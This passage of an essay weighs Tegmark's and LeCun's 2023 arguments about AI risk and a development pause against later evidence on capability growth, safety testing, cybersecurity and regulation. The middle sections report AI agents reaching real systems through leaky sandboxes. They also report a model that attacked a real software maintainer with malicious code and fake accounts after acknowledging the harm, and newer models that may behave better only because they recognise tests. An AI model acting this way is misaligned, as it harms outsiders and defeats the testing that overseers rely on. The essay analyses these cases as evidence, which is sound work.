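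That autumn, Tegmark publicly asked LeCun again why he thought AI wouldn't kill everyone, and argued that existential risk was a separate question from open source. LeCun replied on 29 October that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture their regulators. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control what everyone read and saw.

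Tegmark was right that the two questions are separate, since companies may exploit a fear that is well founded. But LeCun's worry is relevant to a pause, because any rule needs a threshold, and large companies can usually comply with one more easily than small ones. He objected in particular to limits based on computing power, which the Future of Life Institute had suggested in its FAQ. He recalled that the United States had once controlled exports of computers above one gigaflop (a billion calculations per second), and that in 2000 the PlayStation 2 exceeded the limit. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called concentrated power over closed AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

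By 2025 LeCun was careful to say that LLMs were useful, and a dead end only as a route to superintelligence. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records him comparing the risk of AI with that of aeroplanes and again recommending objective-driven systems. He also described his preferred kind of world model, a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and ignores unpredictable details. It might predict that a falling glass will break without predicting where every splinter will land.

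LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its seed round, according to Capacity. Fortune (2025) reported that he had said world models might take about a decade to mature. He now has a large financial interest in LLMs falling short, but he expected them to before he founded the company. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reported this opinion a week before the Toronto debate.

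LeCun's expectations for superintelligence may have moved towards Mitchell's. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reported that when asked in February 2026 whether it would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. In June he criticised the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, although he is one of its harshest critics. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

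The idea of slowing AI came up again in September 2026, this time from inside the industry. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing development without stopping it, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was opposed.

In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun rejected the idea of slowing AI development, according to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets, and that progress would come gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that developers could fine-tune LLMs to avoid dangerous answers. He had been much less comfortable with LLMs in 2023, when he told Griffiths that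 they were "intrinsically unsafe" and that anyone who expected them to reach human-level intelligence had reason to worry. He also predicted that they would disappear within five years.

Two weeks before the Seoul event, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. He said the agents had done what people asked of them and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". That may well be true, but sandboxes were part of his own plan for testing AI safely. In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of open models to keep control of AI, calling this "a new form of medieval obscurantism". According to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, Anthropic replied that it had never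 sought a ban on open models.

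## Where they disagreed, and the evidence since 2023

Tegmark and LeCun disagreed about four things that later events can help decide: how quickly AI would improve and by what route, whether tests would reveal danger in time, whether defenders would stay ahead of attackers, and whether a pause could work in practice. On stage, they argued about testing and attackers. Their most specific predictions about speed come from interviews Griffiths recorded before the debate, and the question of enforcing a pause comes from LeCun's April 2023 conversation with Ng.

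### The speed and path of progress

LeCun bet that LLMs like ChatGPT would disappear within five years, by June 2028. He also told Griffiths that it was hard to keep a top AI system running for an hour without a crash. Tegmark cited people who expected superhuman AI within two years at most, but nobody had built it by June 2025. He relied on their forecasts when he said there was no time for ten more years of self-regulation.

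The best-known measure of the pace since then is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives an AI model the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

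where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

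These numbers don't test LeCun's remark about crashes. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and an AI agent usually finishes the same task several times faster. LeCun also told Griffiths that AI would grow exponentially for a while and eventually level off. The trend fits that prediction, though it has not levelled off yet.

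The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which nobody can check from the public data.

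A larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to half, so the 50% time horizon for OpenAI's own work was perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) made a similar comparison at 80% success and found a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from other test scores, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. OpenAI's agents were still improving quickly, having completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

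Work that requires judgement is harder for the models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

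The leading models are still built on LLMs. Their developers have added reinforcement learning, had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and let them use other software. LeCun told Griffiths that the replacements for LLMs would be able to reason and perhaps plan. He was right that developers would want those abilities, but they added them to LLMs, which he had expected them to abandon. With 18 months left, his prediction looks likely to fail.

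Tegmark's concern about speed has more support now than in 2023, because AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather keep than the best human research team. But outsiders can't check METR's estimate. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

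Anyone will be able to settle LeCun's bet in June 2028 by checking whether the leading systems still produce text one piece at a time or whether something like his world models has replaced them. The disagreement about superhuman AI depends more on tasks without a checkable answer. If METR's researchers start using evaluations that a model designed without help, the main remaining reason to expect LLMs to stall will be much weaker. If time horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling for two more years and model-designed evaluations are still useless, LeCun will have been substantially right about the limits of LLMs, even if LLMs haven't disappeared.

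### Whether testing catches danger in time

An incident in July 2026 is relevant both to LeCun's plan to test each system before building a smarter one and to Tegmark's doubt that people would survive every mistake.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting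 it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

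Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. To find out how far this explained its conduct, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the run from just before the attack with a simulated internet. To the model's notes on its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

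This casts doubt on any test that consists of asking a model what it would do. It also counts against Mitchell's reliance on common sense, because Mythos 5 could often give the right answer but then did the opposite.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer models had lower rates, with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

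LeCun could fairly call this an example of his method, since testers found a serious fault, nobody was harmed, and the developer's next models behaved better. The episode also shows that AI can make small, survivable mistakes before any fatal one, which Tegmark's argument about superhuman AI gave people little reason to expect.

But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 consider that its alignment might be under test, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at noticing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI.

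At OpenAI the rate rose with each more capable model, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32%. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles rather than because it recognised that the attack was wrong, so its zero is not very reassuring. The 32% may be too high, since GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

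A clean result also would not rule out rare failures. If a model does nothing wrong in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, or 1% for 300 runs. People give the leading models millions of tasks a day, so a fault far too rare for such a test to detect could still occur regularly in use.

Developers also don't always notice a failure when it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the company's models got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found one case from January 2026 only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts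 and found nothing else as serious. The seven-month delay matters more for LeCun's plan than the configuration mistake does, because a developer who doesn't know about a failure will carry on to the next model without fixing it.

Developers also have some say in whether outsiders test their models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company released the model without first giving it to the institute (AISI), which it had never done before. AISI did include Mythos 5.1 in its October study, where the model scored 0.3%.

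To settle this disagreement, developers could use their tests to predict how often a model will fail in use and publish that rate before each release. Auditors could then count the actual failures. If the forecasts held up over several generations, including for models that can recognise a test, there would be good reason to trust LeCun's step-by-step approach. A model that passed every test and then did serious damage would be strong evidence for Tegmark's position, but if the damage were the kind he fears, that evidence would come too late to prevent it.

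### Whether defenders keep the advantage

LeCun expected defenders to have the more powerful AI, while Tegmark feared what one malicious user could do with AI. The best evidence so far comes from computer security, where both attackers and defenders now use AI on a large scale.

Attackers have clearly benefited. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that on 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

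Its last point favors LeCun, because defenders who carry out ordinary precautions well are still mostly safe, whatever AI the attackers have. But he argued that defenders would have better AI, and here the attackers got theirs from the same suppliers or used open models that were only slightly worse.

Defenders have used AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

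Finding a flaw only helps if somebody fixes it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller projects may be struggling to keep up. In a public list of flaws that Anthropic had found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, but the true share could be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the list.

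LeCun's claim holds up reasonably well for a company with Microsoft's resources, but much less well for a volunteer who receives hundreds of AI-written bug reports. Good people may have more money in total, but it isn't necessarily spent on the software that has the flaws.

For software, we could come close to settling the matter by comparing the time from a flaw's discovery to the first attack with the time until most users have installed the fix. LeCun is right as long as the fix usually comes first. We wouldn't learn much from this comparison about biological weapons, where there is no quick equivalent of a software update. For those, we would need controlled trials of whether AI helps inexperienced people with practical laboratory work. LeCun denied that LLMs could provide such help.

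### Whether a pause could be enforced

No laboratory is known to have paused because of the letter. In May 2023, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. OpenAI came closest to pausing. Altman told a US Senate committee the same month that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that was OpenAI's own schedule, and he had already criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Ng correctly predicted that rivals would not agree to slow down, but his claim that a pause was unenforceable remained untested because no government tried to enforce one.

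In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against a single company. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

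This is evidence about only part of a national pause. The government stopped people from using finished models, which is easy to check because anyone can try to log in. It did not stop a training run. Anthropic still had the models' parameters and could go on developing new models privately. To enforce the pause that Tegmark's institute asked for, officials would need to know what was running inside data centres.

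Some members of Congress want to give the government such powers. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the publication Transformer compared three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closer to Tegmark's position because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's doubling time held for those 18 months, time horizons would grow 32-fold before the limits applied.

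Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). All of these efforts concern a national pause. They are much more than the pause letter achieved in 2023, but none has stopped a training run so far.

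Recent evidence has also weakened the Future of Life Institute's idea of basing the threshold for a pause on the computation used in a training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, had used that figure to decide which models companies must report. A pause with the same threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

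A government could lower the threshold every year. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. To remain equally strict, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, and it would apply to a growing number of smaller companies and university laboratories. That is close to LeCun's objection to limits on computing power. Lawmakers could set the threshold by capability instead, but a developer would then have to train a model at least partly before learning that it was over the limit, and would have to rely on the tests being accurate.

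Kaplan's account is a problem for both kinds of pause, but especially for an international one. American inspectors could visit American companies and read their records, but a foreign government that wanted to cheat could hide a small training run more easily than a large one. Still, Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so countries that agreed to count and monitor each other's chips would gain some control over its pace.

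The strongest evidence against a pause in only one country is how close the competition is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If the United States stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, they would catch up after three months and be three months ahead by the end.

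That calculation probably overstates how fast Chinese developers would catch up. American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, and developers who are behind can learn from the leader's published work and its models' answers, so they would have less to copy if the leader stopped. But the short lag would be another problem even if Chinese developers slowed down too. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw a model because people reached it through Anthropic's computers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a pause could only prevent new releases.

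Ng would be proved wrong about a national pause if a court order or a new law stopped a training run at one American company and inspectors could confirm that the others had stopped too. An international pause would be harder to demonstrate, because the United States and China would have to agree to stop at the same level, and each would have to show that it could detect a run the other was trying to hide. They could try this first with a short pause and a few declared data centres, where a failure would do little harm. Tegmark expects China to restrain its own companies out of self-interest. A Chinese law against superintelligence, enforced on a company such as Zhipu, would be much better evidence for that than Musk's story about glum officials.
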